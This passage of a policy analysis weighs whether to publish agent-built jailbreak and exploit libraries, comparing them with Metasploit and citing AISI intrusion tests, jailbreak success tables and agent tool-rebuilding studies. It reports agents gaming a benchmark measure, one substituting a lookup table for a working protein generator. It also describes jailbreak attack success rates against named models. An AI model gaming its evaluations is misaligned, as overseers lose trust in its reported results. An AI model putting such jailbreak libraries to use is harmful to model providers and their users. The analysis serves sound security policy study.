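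For software exploits, success in a test is closer to harm because a working exploit can give real access to a machine. But the test often ends there, while a real attacker still has to avoid detection and find something worth stealing or damaging.

### Whether stronger models make libraries redundant

If a model can work out new attacks for itself, an attacker may not need a library. AISI's December 2026 test is the best evidence for this objection. It used a simulated network called Zero Energy, which represents a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built the network with input from the National Cyber Security Centre and followed many standard defensive practices. Unlike in its earlier test networks, AISI did not plant a way in.

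GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 12, as an unrelated infrastructure fault ended the other run. According to Thesis9, AISI said that both models did "original and experimental security research", which it had not seen in its test networks before. They formed and tested hypotheses and built their own tools, whereas earlier models had applied known techniques. They had no internet access, so they couldn't look up papers or download attacks during the test.

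A library could hardly have improved the success rate on this network, but it might have saved money. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run cost more than three times as much as its cheapest run, which cost about $50 and took 5 hours 18 minutes. AISI did not test the models with a library, so we don't know whether better information would have made the slower runs more like the fastest.

The test also gave the models several advantages. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, and nobody was monitoring the network or responding to the attack. A set-up mistake gave the models more internal access than AISI had intended, so they started roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold. The network had no cloud systems or real users and was smaller than most corporate networks, so it had fewer ways in but also less to search. AISI nevertheless calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling",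 because a test can't measure how much more a model could do once the model has passed it.

A library could still make a difference on some harder tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results from FrontierCyber, which tests whether models can find unknown flaws in real software and hardware.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
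| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty labels are only a rough guide, since both models did better on Hard tasks than on Medium ones. But GPT-6 Astra failed most of the tasks above Easy. Published techniques might help with some of those failures, but the results don't show how many were due to missing knowledge.

Many attackers also can't use the strongest models without their safeguards. They may have to rely on open models, which trail the best closed ones on cyber tasks. AISI cautions that its earlier estimate of this gap doesn't predict whether open models will match the closed models' more recent jumps. If open models fall further behind, a library might be worth more to the people who use them. *Claudini* provides weak evidence for this. The open model Kimi K2.6 came close to Claude Opus 4.6 when both had the full library, but the team didn't test Kimi without it.

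A model that can do original research may still need published work. The Astra models presumably learned a great deal about security from public sources in training. A library could add attacks that appeared after training ended, or details that the model doesn't reliably recall.

Stronger models do reduce the value of a finished library in another way, because they make it easier to rebuild. At Jailbreak Foundry's average speed, converting all 30 of its attacks in sequence would take

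30 × 28.2 minutes ≈ 14 hours

Someone with a converter who downloads the modules saves only that and the work of checking them, however useful the attacks are. The objection therefore applies more strongly to the value of any particular collection than to the value of collecting.

### The comparison nobody has run

No published study seems to have measured how much better a capable agent performs with a library made from papers than with the papers themselves. Such a study would test one current model on the same new targets, with the same budget, in four conditions: with no attack material, with the papers, with the papers and their code, and with a library made from them. The difference in performance between the last two conditions would be the uplift from converting the material into a library. Repeating the test with a weaker model would show whether the library becomes less useful as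 models improve.

Existing experiments test parts of this design but not the main comparison. Security agents have used knowledge bases since at least *CRAKEN (2025)*, so someone may have studied a narrower version of the question.

The experiment would need about 1,570 independent results in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference around a 50% success rate. That is realistic for agents, since Wu and colleagues ran 4,800 tests on each of three models for Paper2Skill. If the subjects were people and each contributed one result, comparing two conditions would take more than 3,000 participants, about 20 times as many as RAND had. Trials with people can therefore realistically detect only a large uplift, unless each participant attempts many tasks.

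## Comparison with Metasploit and other exploit frameworks

Developers of agent-built attack libraries can cite open exploit frameworks such as Metasploit as a precedent. Security professionals have shared working exploits through such frameworks for more than twenty years, and many now use the frameworks daily. If the new libraries are the same kind of tool, the same rules should arguably apply to them.

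### What an exploit framework does

H. D. Moore started Metasploit in 2003 as a portable network tool. The security company Rapid7 bought it in 2009 and still offers the framework as free, open-source software alongside a paid edition.

A standalone exploit is often a one-off program with its own options. Metasploit gives exploits a common interface by splitting an attack into two parts. The exploit module uses one flaw to get into a system, and the payload is the code that runs once the attacker is in. A user picks a module, enters the target's address, picks a payload and runs them, with much the same commands for every flaw. Someone who writes a module for a new flaw can reuse existing payloads. Metasploit contains more than 2,000 exploits and hundreds of payloads.

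Anyone can submit a Metasploit module, but a team of Rapid7 employees and senior outside contributors reviews each submission. The framework is intended for penetration testers, whom organisations hire to attack their systems, but criminals and spies use it too. Researchers often release a module alongside a security advisory to show how serious a flaw is.

Exploit-DB and Nuclei are often discussed alongside exploit frameworks, but they do different jobs. Exploit-DB is a searchable archive of exploits and proofs of concept, maintained by the company Offensive Security. It has no common interface for running them. Nuclei is an open-source scanner whose users contribute templates, which are short files that describe how to test for a particular flaw. Most templates only check whether the flaw is present, so a template is usually not a full exploit.

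Cobalt Strike is a commercial product that simulates an attacker, mainly after the initial break-in. The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says* reports that it dates from 2012 and that the security firm Fortra bought it in 2020. Criminals use pirated copies. According to Microsoft, attackers used one in 2021 against Ireland's health service, where they took over more than 80% of the IT system.

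Jailbreak Foundry is the agent-built system closest to Metasploit, since its modules share most of their code and run in one framework. JailbreakBench's archive of prompts is more like Exploit-DB.

### The argument by analogy

The argument is that people feared open frameworks would arm attackers, but defenders came to depend on them. Since agent-built libraries are the same kind of thing, the argument goes, everyone should treat them as they now treat the frameworks.

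Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if publishing the frameworks was a good idea. The fact that defenders depend on them doesn't establish this, since defenders may need a tool partly because attackers have it.

*Advanced Pasta Threat* (Litvak, 2020) describes a long and fierce dispute over open offensive tools. Critics say that free tools arm attackers and save them from having to develop their own. Supporters reply that the tools educate defenders, keep penetration testers up to date and bring new people into an understaffed industry. Litvak, whose research for the security company Intezer examined how attackers use these tools, wrote that very little evidence supported either side. Somewhat more evidence exists now, but most of it concerns published exploit code in general, and none of the studies below isolates the effect of Metasploit.

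### Whether published exploit code increases attacks

The largest estimate comes from Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7*, a study with Kenna Security that covered 13 million devices and other assets at nearly 500 organisations. Flaws with public exploit code had nearly 15 times the exploitation activity of flaws without it, and attackers used them against six times as many organisations. For flaws that let an attacker run code remotely, the difference in activity was almost 30-fold. When exploit code came out before the patch, exploitation began 98 days earlier on average.

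These are correlations, and part of the difference must come from which flaws people choose to write exploits for. A flaw that is easy to exploit and present on many machines interests researchers and criminals alike, so attackers would use it more than most even if nobody published code. Other figures from the same research also limit how much publication can explain. Help Net Security's *When exploit code precedes a patch, attackers gain a massive head start* reports that public exploit code exists for only 6.5% of flaws, and that about two-thirds of the exploitations observed at organisations involved no known published code. If the remaining third all came from that 6.5%, a flaw with code was exploited about seven times as often as one without:

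(1/3 ÷ 0.065) ÷ (2/3 ÷ 0.935) ≈ 7

Seven is well below 15, presumably because the two figures are based on different ways of counting exploitation. With either figure the association is strong, but most of the observed exploitation did not depend on published code.

Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms to compare coordinated disclosure with full disclosure, in which the finder tells everyone at once. Full disclosure led to attacks that started earlier and reached more of the possible targets, but they also ended sooner, so the total number of attacks was about the same. This is compatible with the Cyentia Institute's 15-fold difference, because the Cyentia Institute compared flaws with and without public exploit code, whereas Mitra and Ransbotham compared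 two routes to publication.

The two studies conflict over whether publicity makes defenders act faster. In a summary for LSE Business Review, Ransbotham and Mitra argue that attackers gave up earlier because countermeasures had arrived earlier. The Cyentia Institute found that releasing exploit code before a patch did not lead to earlier patching, and that detection signatures (the patterns security software uses to recognise an attack) came out more slowly. Its evidence on patching is more direct, since Ransbotham and Mitra inferred the defenders' response from the attackers' behaviour. But that evidence concerns code released before a patch, and a Metasploit module released afterwards could have a different effect.

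*Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) found that flaws with a published patch attracted more attacks on average than secret flaws or public flaws without a patch. After the study controlled for time, a patch for an already public flaw reduced attacks. A patch for a secret flaw caused a spike in attacks that then faded. Attackers probably learned of the flaw from the patch, as the agent did in Epoch AI's Firefox experiment. Exploit code released with or after a patch probably does less harm than code released before one, because attackers already have information from the patch.

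Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) found that full disclosure had a larger effect in periods when people reported more vulnerabilities, perhaps because attackers take advantage of overworked defenders. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) reports that March and April 2026 had the most new CVE identifiers since the system began in 1999. Firefox alone had 423 security fixes in April, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025. If this pattern still holds, publishing exploits is riskier in years like 2026.

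### How soon exploits and attacks follow

Most flaws never get a public exploit, but those that do tend to get one quickly. Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2020), in *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines*, followed 75,807 flaws over six years and found public exploits for 3,164, or about 4%. The median time to publication was two days, but the mean was 91 days because some exploits took far longer.

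The share of flaws with public code depends heavily on which flaws and what kind of code researchers count. It was 4% in this study and 6.5% in the Kenna data, but about half of the flaws that Ullah and colleagues gave CVE-Genie had a public proof of concept. The flaws in the CVE-Genie set were more recent and all in open-source software, and not every proof of concept is a full exploit.

Estimates of how fast attacks begin differ, even on whether they start before or after a fix. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026) gives Google's estimates, which match the fall Madhavapeddy described, from 63 days after the fix to seven days before it. The average had reached one day before the fix in 2024. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* tracks how long a flaw takes to reach the US government's list of flaws known to be under attack.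 The median time fell from 8.5 days to 5, and the mean from 61 to 28.5. The government lists a flaw only after someone has confirmed an attack, so Rapid7's figures will be longer.

Both measures show attacks speeding up, but most of the decline in Google's measure had happened by 2024, when agents were much worse at writing exploits. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), an annual report on break-ins investigated by Google's Mandiant unit, also doesn't attribute most of 2025's successful intrusions to AI.

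When attacks begin before a fix exists, published exploit code mainly helps later attackers. *Oh, what people would do with my knife?* (Al Alsadi, Kustosch and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier report in which attackers took a little over an hour on average to use a newly published proof of concept, and a more recent case in which they took 22 minutes. In December 2025, attackers used a public proof of concept for React2Shell, a critical flaw in a popular web technology, to target more than 50 organisations within hours, according to SC Media's *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world*. These are extreme cases, and attackers ignore most published exploits.

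### How often attackers use public tools

Attackers often use open-source and commercial testing tools. MITRE's *Obtain Capabilities*, part of a public catalogue of attackers' methods, lists many groups that have acquired them. Intezer's *Using YARA Rules to Turn Open Source Against Malware* describes a review of thousands of threat reports since 2015, in which references to open-source offensive tools rose steadily. The tools give unskilled groups capabilities they couldn't develop themselves and save skilled groups effort they can spend on other work.

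Estimates of how common the tools are differ by a factor of ten or more, mostly because they are shares of different things.

| Source | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded Future | Unaltered Cobalt Strike among attackers' control servers, 2020 | 13.5% |
| Elastic, 2023 report | Metasploit, Cobalt Strike and similar tools among all signature events | 5.7% |
| Elastic, 2024 report | Cobalt Strike, Metasploit and similar tools among malware alerts | about 54% |
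| Recorded Future | Cobalt Strike among control servers for offensive security tools, 2024 | about two-thirds |
| Mandiant | Investigations with Cobalt Strike, 2021 | over 25% |
| Mandiant | Investigations with Cobalt Strike, 2025 | 2% |

The first row comes from Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company. It found more than 10,000 control servers that year, according to TechRadar's *Cybercriminals are turning security tools into a means of attack*. The two figures from the security company Elastic appear in Data Centre Solutions' *Elastic Global Threat Report 2023 reveals dominance of ransomware* (2023) and Elastic (2024). Use of the tools almost certainly didn't grow tenfold in a year, and the two percentages seem to be shares of different sets of alerts.

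The last three rows can all be true, though they seem to conflict. Recorded Future (2025) compared Cobalt Strike with other offensive tools, so the tool could lead that group while becoming rare in the break-ins that Mandiant investigates. Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* still ranked it first among such tools, but its share of detected servers fell, partly because the company had started looking for more kinds of server.

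A crackdown on pirated copies may explain part of Cobalt Strike's decline. From 2023, Fortra worked with Microsoft and a health-sector group to remove them, and it reports that the number seen in use fell by 80% in two years. In a separate three-year police operation, internet providers took down 593 of 690 flagged addresses. A falling share for one tool doesn't mean fewer attacks, because criminals can switch to another. But as the owner of a commercial product, Fortra could enforce licences and change the software to make copying harder, while nobody has that control over an open framework once people have downloaded it.

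### What defenders gain

*Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (Dang, Li et al., 2025) calls proofs of concept crucial for checking reported flaws. Defenders have other uses for published exploits too. Penetration testers need working exploits to show a client what an attacker could do. Teams that write detection rules can study the same tools that attackers will use. *Offensive Security Tooling is Great, Here is a Defender Telling You Why* (Hartong, 2020) emphasises this benefit for mature teams.

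When attackers borrow public code, defenders know what to look for. Litvak, for example, wrote rules that detect pieces of open-source attack code inside other malware. The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* reports that Intezer used one such library to find many samples of tools from the hacking group Lazarus that security products had almost entirely missed.

The second premise is largely true as a description of how people work. The tools' safety benefit is much less clear, because no study here compares organisations with and without them. Companies could already buy commercial frameworks, such as Core Impact, for the same work. Metasploit therefore made the most difference to people who couldn't afford those products, including small security teams, students and small-time criminals.

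Many defenders also support publication only with conditions. The JKU post *Disclosing Proof-of-Concept (PoC) Exploits for Vulnerabilities* takes a defender's view and describes a rough consensus in favour of coordinated disclosure. The hard cases are flaws with a fix that few people have installed. In March 2021, a week after Microsoft patched a flaw in its Exchange mail server, a researcher put a proof of concept for it on GitHub, a code-sharing site that Microsoft owns. Most servers were still unprotected. Microsoft removed the code and faced heavy criticism. Help Net Security's *Is it OK to publish PoC exploits for vulnerabilities and patches?* notes that dozens of versions are now on the site despite the removal.

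### Whether agent-built libraries are the same kind of thing

Like Metasploit and other exploit frameworks, the collections that AI agents build from security papers turn published attacks into parts that people can reuse on new targets. The two kinds of collection differ mostly in how entries are added and how they go out of date.

| | Metasploit | Agent-built jailbreak libraries |
|---|---|---|
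| Author of an entry | A person | A language model working from a paper or its own attempts |
| Review before inclusion | Rapid7 staff and senior contributors | Mostly automated checks of varying strictness |
| Time to inclusion | As long as volunteers and reviewers need | Often minutes once the agent has the paper |
| Fix for the target | Usually a patch | Partial defences, with no complete fix |
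| Useful life of an entry | Until the target's owner patches it, sometimes years | Uncertain, and different for each model |
| New attacks | People write them | Some systems write their own |

#### Authorship and review

Human authorship matters mainly because a person decides what to publish. Al Alsadi and colleagues interviewed 16 developers of proofs of concept, whose work ranged from simple crash demonstrations to finished attack tools. Their decisions depended on how the software's maker had responded, on legal risks and on their experience with earlier disclosures. The sample was small and all male, and some of them may have wanted to look responsible. They also shifted responsibility for misuse onto others. Human judgment therefore doesn't guarantee restraint, but it does allow someone to publish a weaker version or wait.

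An automatic converter makes no such decision. Even when researchers withhold their code to prevent misuse, it can often rebuild the attack from the paper's text, as Jailbreak Foundry did.

Metasploit's review is a safeguard, but it also makes the entries more useful. Unreviewed code is already plentiful. In a Leiden University thesis, The (2026) counted more than 93,000 GitHub repositories with proofs of concept, covering only 6,531 flaws. El Yadmani, The and Gadyatskaya (2022) warn in *Beyond the Surface* that such code is not guaranteed to come from a trustworthy source. An agent that collects attacks without careful checks may end up with a collection more like these repositories than like Metasploit.

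Poor entries can also make an agent worse. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 AI penetration-testing frameworks on the same challenges. Removing the knowledge bases from six of them clearly improved the scores of three. One rose from 42 points to 57 and another from 83 to 90, mainly because the stored material often didn't match the target and misled the agent. Knowledge bases helped reliably only when they contained good, tested proofs of concept for specific known flaws.

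This seems to conflict with the earlier evidence that agents benefit from memory, but that memory was mostly lessons from the system's own attempts at similar tasks. Peng and colleagues tested outside knowledge, which is closer to what a library of papers would provide. In the tests involving a known flaw, agents identified the right CVE but failed to build a working attack in about 57% of cases. A tested module would supply that attack, so the libraries most useful to an agent may be the ones most like Metasploit.

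Human reviewers can't keep up with unlimited submissions. Happe and colleagues describe how the cURL project, which maintains a widely used networking tool, stopped paying for security reports in early 2026. Reports had reached a record number, and the valid share had fallen from a long-term 15% to 5% in 2025, largely because of AI-generated reports. The reports later became much better, but the maintainers then had to spend hours a day on good ones. A library that required human review would have the same problem if agents supplied its entries, and would lose much of its speed.

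#### Fixes and the life of an entry

Software flaws usually have patches, but people install them slowly. The Cyentia Institute found that organisations fixed half of their Google and Microsoft vulnerabilities in about 22 days, but took over 900 days to do the same for SAP and Linux software. A Metasploit module can therefore remain useful for years after the patch comes out.

With hosted AI models, by contrast, a filter against a known jailbreak is only a partial defence, but the provider can apply it for every user at once, so a particular entry might stop working overnight. Providers can't do this for models with public weights, because they can't update copies that people have already downloaded.

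This makes it hard to say which kind of collection ages faster. A single jailbreak probably stops working against a well-maintained hosted model sooner than an exploit stops working against neglected servers, but the method behind the jailbreak may outlast any one software flaw. A library that keeps only finished prompts would therefore become outdated quickly, and one that keeps templates for generating new prompts should last longer. Testing the same library month after month would settle the question, but most papers so far report results from a single period.

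#### New entries and new models

Metasploit lets users combine exploits with payloads, but each new combination still relies on a flaw that someone has written a module for. Some newer systems can add attacks that no person wrote, by merging old methods or learning from failure. A review of such a system's library therefore doesn't cover the attacks it adds later.

Unlike exploit modules, agent-based tools can also improve without any work by their developers, because users can replace the language model inside them. Happe and colleagues report that the success rate of one of their own testing agents, *cochise*, rose by a factor of 16 to 25 with a newer generation of models.

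Happe and colleagues argue that earlier tools were limited in at least one of three ways: what they could do, what damage they could cause and who could use them. If one limit was lost, the other two could compensate. Metasploit made exploits available to many more people, but its modules were a fixed, curated set and the operator chose the target. Happe and colleagues believe that no earlier class of offensive tool loosened all three limits at once, as autonomous agents do.

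The argument is conceptual, and nobody has measured how much the remaining limits used to help. It also applies better to some systems than to others. The analogy with Metasploit is reasonable for a finished jailbreak module in a test suite, which attacks the model its user chooses and returns text, so it is bounded in much the same way as a Metasploit module. The analogy is weak for an agent that reads new papers, writes attacks and tries them on live systems by itself, because the agent lacks those bounds even if it uses the same library.

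### The reply that this is an old trend

Security work has been moving towards automation for decades, and language models could be seen as only continuing this trend. Scanners replaced manual checks, and fuzzers, which feed programs random input to find crashes, replaced some of the manual search for flaws. Metasploit can import a scanner's results and match them to its modules.

Automated attack planning also predates language models. A survey by He and colleagues includes two systems without language models for comparison. One uses a classical planning program that observes, plans and acts in a loop, much like a modern agent. The other learns by trial and error and replays past decisions, an early form of the memory that newer systems use. The first testing assistants based on language models were in one way a step back, because a person had to type in their commands and report the results.

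Automation alone doesn't make these tools a new category. But earlier tools mainly automated searching for, choosing and running attacks, while people still had to turn a written description of an attack into something a machine could use. Agents now automate that step too, which removes the main limit on how fast a collection can grow. Metasploit has added roughly 100 exploits a year on average since 2003, while Jailbreak Foundry needed about half an hour per attack. The comparison is unfair to Metasploit, whose modules are usually harder to write and go through human review, but the difference in speed is large enough that it would remain after a substantial adjustment.

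A long trend wouldn't justify keeping old rules anyway, because each step, even a small one, could shorten the time defenders have between a patch and the first exploit.

### Which differences matter for policy

AI authorship isn't a good reason to treat an entry differently. A working template does the same thing whoever wrote it, and people also publish dangerous code. Rules aimed at AI authorship would restrict harmless test suites but not hand-written attack tools.

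It matters more whether the developer releases a fixed collection of attacks or a converter that produces new ones from papers. Reviewers can test each attack in a fixed collection and leave out the worst, as Metasploit's can. A developer who releases a converter can't know which papers people will give it or which model they will run it on. Approving today's version therefore provides less assurance about next year's, and a policy that covers only the collection would miss the converter, which is more important.

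The timing of release should also depend on whether there is a fix to wait for. Existing practice for software exploits carries over fairly well, since an agent's exploit is as easy to delay as a person's. Delaying the release of a jailbreak gives the provider of a hosted model time to train its filters, but it does little for people who run an older open model. Happe and colleagues argue that coordinated disclosure is practically infeasible for general-purpose agents, because they don't target a particular flaw and so the developer has no one specific to warn. That is true of the agent itself, but the developer can still report each attack the agent finds or converts.

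Finally, developers have no practical way to withdraw an open tool once they have released it for public download. Fortra could act against pirated copies of Cobalt Strike because it owned the product, and even then it needed years of help from Microsoft and the police. Microsoft couldn't keep one proof of concept off its own site. The developer of an agent-built library can offer it to a limited group first and open it up later.

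## The argument for publishing these tools, premise by premise

A developer who has built a library of attacks, or an agent that builds one, can publish it for anyone to download or keep it private. A third option is managed access, which means releasing a tool only to vetted users or under conditions. The argument for open publication has four premises:

- Defenders gain, because they need working versions of current attacks to test their systems.
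- Attackers who want such a tool would build it anyway.
- The ingredients are already public, so the tool reveals nothing new.
- Withholding doesn't work, because other people can rebuild the tool from its description.

The strongest form of the argument holds that publication is justified, even if it does some harm, when attackers gain little that they couldn't soon have had anyway and defenders gain more. Happe and colleagues apply much the same test when they say developers should withhold a tool that lowers the barrier to misuse significantly more than it helps defence. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much these tools help each side.

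The premises seem to conflict, because if these tools are so easy to rebuild that attackers gain nothing from a download, defenders shouldn't gain much either. The best reply is that defenders need more of the library, since they have to check a system against every known attack, while an attacker needs only one that works. At Jailbreak Foundry's average speed, a published library of 30 attacks saves a defender about 14 hours of conversion, but it saves an attacker who already knows which attack to use only 28 minutes.

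The argument also requires open publication to be better than managed access, not just better than secrecy. Defenders who would pass vetting get the tool either way, so open publication helps only people who wouldn't apply or wouldn't be approved, such as students, small companies and attackers.

### Defenders gain

Jailbreak Foundry's tests show how a defender can use a library of attacks to compare models. Fang and colleagues ran all 30 of their converted attacks on ten models, with the same benchmark, the same judge and each attack's default settings. Each attack's results are therefore comparable across models, though the attacks still differ in how many attempts they make.

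The attacks succeeded 29.5% of the time on average against OpenAI's GPT-5.1, but individual success rates ranged from 0% (for six attacks) to 94%. Against GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the average was only 9.1%, and half of the attacks never worked. But one attack succeeded 82% of the time and another 51%, and these two account for almost half of the successes against that model.

A single average can therefore be misleading. It also depends on which attacks happen to be in the library. If Fang and colleagues had added another 30 attacks that all failed on GPT-5.1, the average would have been

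(30 × 29.5% + 30 × 0%) ÷ 60 ≈ 14.8%

The model would have looked twice as safe, and the attack with the 94% success rate would have worked as well as before.

Testing with only one attack is riskier still. TAP, for example, never succeeded against GPT-5.1 in these tests. The type of attack that did best on average succeeded 71.5% of the time on GPT-4 but only 26.8% on GPT-5.1. Another type reached 50.9% on GPT-5.1. Fang and colleagues recommend testing with a small but diverse set of attacks, which a library makes much easier.

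All ten models are now old, so these figures are weak evidence of how well current models resist attacks. But models still differed widely in the newer Paper2Skill tests.

Finding a weakness only helps if somebody fixes it. In Jailbreak Foundry's tests, an attack from an October 2024 paper still worked 78% of the time on GPT-5.1, which came out about a year later, so publication alone evidently hadn't led OpenAI to fix the weakness. Some older attacks failed completely, but general improvements in safety training could explain that. A score of zero may also reflect the test, since TAP later had some success against the newer GPT-5.4 in JailbreakSkill's experiments.

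Defenders also can't yet use Jailbreak Foundry to choose a repair. Fang and colleagues suggest that a future version could convert papers on defences as well and run every attack against every defence.

HarmBench's attack-trained model, Anthropic's retrained classifier and the patches based on AHA's records provide some evidence that collected attacks improve defences. These results mostly concern attacks the defenders already knew about, so protection against new attacks may be weaker. Because the teams that built the defences already had the attacks, their results are better evidence for collecting attacks than for publishing the collection.

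Open release matters more to defenders who don't build models themselves. In *AVISE*, Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi (2026) present an open-source framework for testing AI systems. They argue that such frameworks let practitioners find weaknesses during development and fix them before attackers use them. To demonstrate the framework, they extended a published jailbreak and made it an automated 25-case test. All nine recent models they tested were vulnerable to some degree. A small company could easily run a test of this size, but the automated judge is right only 92% of the time, so about two of the 25 verdicts will be wrong on average.

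Lempinen and colleagues also describe an older open toolkit that relies on researchers to add their own attacks. Adding them is hard, which has limited the toolkit. Agents that convert papers into attacks would remove that obstacle.

A company that uses somebody else's model usually can't retrain it, but it can switch models, add a filter or give the model less access to its systems. The advantage of open publication over managed access depends largely on how many such companies would run the tests and act on the results.

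### Attackers would build the tools anyway

This is probably true of capable groups. Google found a framework that was turning software patches into exploits. Whoever ran it could presumably build a converter for papers too, especially with a published description of how such a converter is organised.

Other attackers use finished tools that developers have published. Happe and colleagues report that somebody used an open-source harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, to hack Thailand's Ministry of Finance autonomously. Google has also described intrusions that used published agent frameworks. We don't know whether these attackers could have succeeded without the tools, and none of the tools seems to have been a library of converted papers.

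The premise also treats the claim that somebody would build the tool as if it meant that everybody who wants the tool would have it. If 5 groups can build a converter and another 500 can only run one, publication raises the number of groups with a converter from 5 to 505. The less skilled groups would probably each do less damage, so the total harm wouldn't rise a hundredfold, but it could still rise a lot.

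Fang and colleagues seem to accept that publication makes a difference. In their impact statement, they warn that their system may lower the barrier to misuse because it makes known attacks easier to reproduce and run at scale. Publishing it couldn't lower that barrier if every attacker would have built the same thing anyway.

Supporters of openness can reply that finished tools also spread without the developer's help. One of the 5 groups could sell its converter to the other 500, and attackers would then have a tool that many defenders lacked.

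Agents are also making it easier to build tools from scratch. Biosecurity researchers at first distinguished between language models, which make knowledge more accessible to novices, and specialised biological models, which extend what experts can do. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (Righetti, Lukosiute and Black) argues that coding agents could help people get around safeguards by modifying harmful biological tools or building their own. The same should apply to attack libraries, since someone who can't write a converter may be able to get an agent to write one.

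If so, fewer attackers will depend on finished tools as agents improve, and publishing any particular tool will do less harm. But this is as much a reason to wait as to publish, because the same release would do less damage a year later. Defenders without access, though, would lose a year of testing.

### The ingredients are already public

The premise is true for a system that only converts papers. Every attack in Jailbreak Foundry's library came from a public paper, but that doesn't mean the library adds no risk.

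The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" for a risk that comes from spreading true information. One of his categories, the attention hazard, covers information that is already public. Pointing to the most dangerous part of a large public literature can increase risk because it saves an attacker the work of finding it.

Research on dual use leads to a similar conclusion. Happe and colleagues apply the life sciences' framework for "dual-use research of concern", meaning research that could be misused to cause serious harm, to hacking tools. They argue that a review board should assess the most dangerous capabilities before publication, and that researchers shouldn't openly publish a model that could sabotage critical infrastructure by itself. They also consider even minor improvements with no scientific novelty alarming if they make attacks cheaper, because attackers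 and defenders have unequal resources. On this view, how much work a library saves matters much more than whether it contains anything new.

Happe and colleagues point out that a biological laboratory is expensive to set up, which limits misuse even by people who have the right information, while an agent costs little to start and almost nothing to copy. Information is therefore a larger part of what a would-be hacker lacks, which makes a good library more dangerous. But low costs also make it easier for attackers to assemble the library themselves.

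Assembling details from across a single paper can help, as it did for Paper2Skill. But some of its packages worked even when their source text didn't describe the attack, so much of the attack evidently came from the models.

Testing the attacks adds more. None of the original papers contained Jailbreak Foundry's full table of 30 attacks on ten models. An attacker who picked one of the 30 at random to use on GPT-5.1 could expect a success rate of 29.5%. With the table, the same attacker could choose the best one:

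94% − 29.5% = 64.5 percentage points

The table is equally useful to a defender, who can see which weakness to fix first. An attacker without it could find the best of the 30 by trying each on a few requests, so the table mainly saves attempts, which helps if the provider blocks accounts that make too many. It becomes outdated whenever the provider improves its filters.

The best defence of the premise is that if an agent can turn a paper into working code in half an hour, a developer who publishes the result isn't giving away much. This argument works well for faithful copies of published jailbreaks, but it is less convincing for test results and for lessons that a system has learned from thousands of its own attempts. It doesn't apply to new attacks, such as the ones *Claudini*'s agents derived from older methods, because those weren't public until somebody released them.

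### Withholding does not work

If a withheld tool is easy to rebuild, withholding it mostly hurts defenders who follow the rules. Two recent cases that don't involve attack libraries provide evidence on this.

#### Rebuilding biological tools from a paper

Some developers of biological AI tools publish their methods but keep the code private, for commercial reasons or to limit misuse. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) explains that safeguards on a private tool may fail if outsiders can rebuild it from limited public information.

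In *ReproBAIT*, AISI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested this by asking four coding agents to rebuild three tools (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026). The open-source tools were ProteinMPNN, which designs protein sequences to fit a given structure, and RFdiffusion3, which generates new protein structures. The third tool designs molecules. Its code is private, and the team doesn't name it because it is commercially sensitive.

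The agents received either the abstract of a tool's paper or the full text. They also got training data, a way to score their own work and 12 hours on one graphics processor, but no internet access. Each agent made three attempts at each tool with each amount of text, which gives 72 attempts in total. The team measured the result as

fidelity = rebuilt tool's score ÷ original tool's score × 100%

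A fidelity of 100% means equal performance on one chosen measure, so the agent may not have copied the whole tool. The table shows average fidelity for the two simpler tools.

| Agent | Private tool, abstract | Private tool, full paper | ProteinMPNN, abstract | ProteinMPNN, full paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 101.6% | 100.7% | 101.0% | 109.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.8% | 99.5% | 82.1% | 90.5% |
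| Kimi K3 | 100.7% | 99.2% | 87.1% | 92.0% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 100.5% | 99.9% | 67.9% | 76.7% |

Claude Opus 5 did better than the original ProteinMPNN, but Muthupandiyan and colleagues attribute this to the agent optimising for the one measure that counted. Having the full paper rather than only the abstract raised average fidelity on ProteinMPNN by 7.7 points but made no real difference on the private tool. An abstract was therefore often enough for these simple tools.

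No agent clearly rebuilt RFdiffusion3, the most complex of the three. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 100%, but it used a lookup table of known protein structures instead of a working generator. The next best agent, Claude Opus 5, scored 60%, and almost none of its structures contained a β-sheet, a very common element of natural proteins. The tool's own training code scored 0% under the same limits, so the agents may not have had enough time.

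The attempts were cheap, averaging $13 to $31 each depending on the tool, or roughly $1,500 for all 72. By comparison, rebuilding AlphaFold2, a well-known earlier protein tool, took dozens of academics. Refusals were also only a small obstacle. Claude Fable 5 refused the tasks, so the team left it out, but the open model Kimi K3 did well on both simpler tools.

The results are less conclusive about withholding tools than they first appear. Only one of the three tools is private, and the team measured its performance by the share of generated molecules that are chemically valid. All four agents scored close to the maximum, but a valid molecule isn't necessarily useful. The measure for ProteinMPNN was more demanding, but its code is public, and the agents may have remembered some of it from training. An automated judge found signs of recall in 17 of the 24 ProteinMPNN attempts, compared with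 3 of 24 for the private tool.

The agents also didn't have to find or collect the training data. Muthupandiyan and colleagues conclude that withholding code "does not by itself assure control" over a tool's capabilities, and they suggest more work on controlling access to data.

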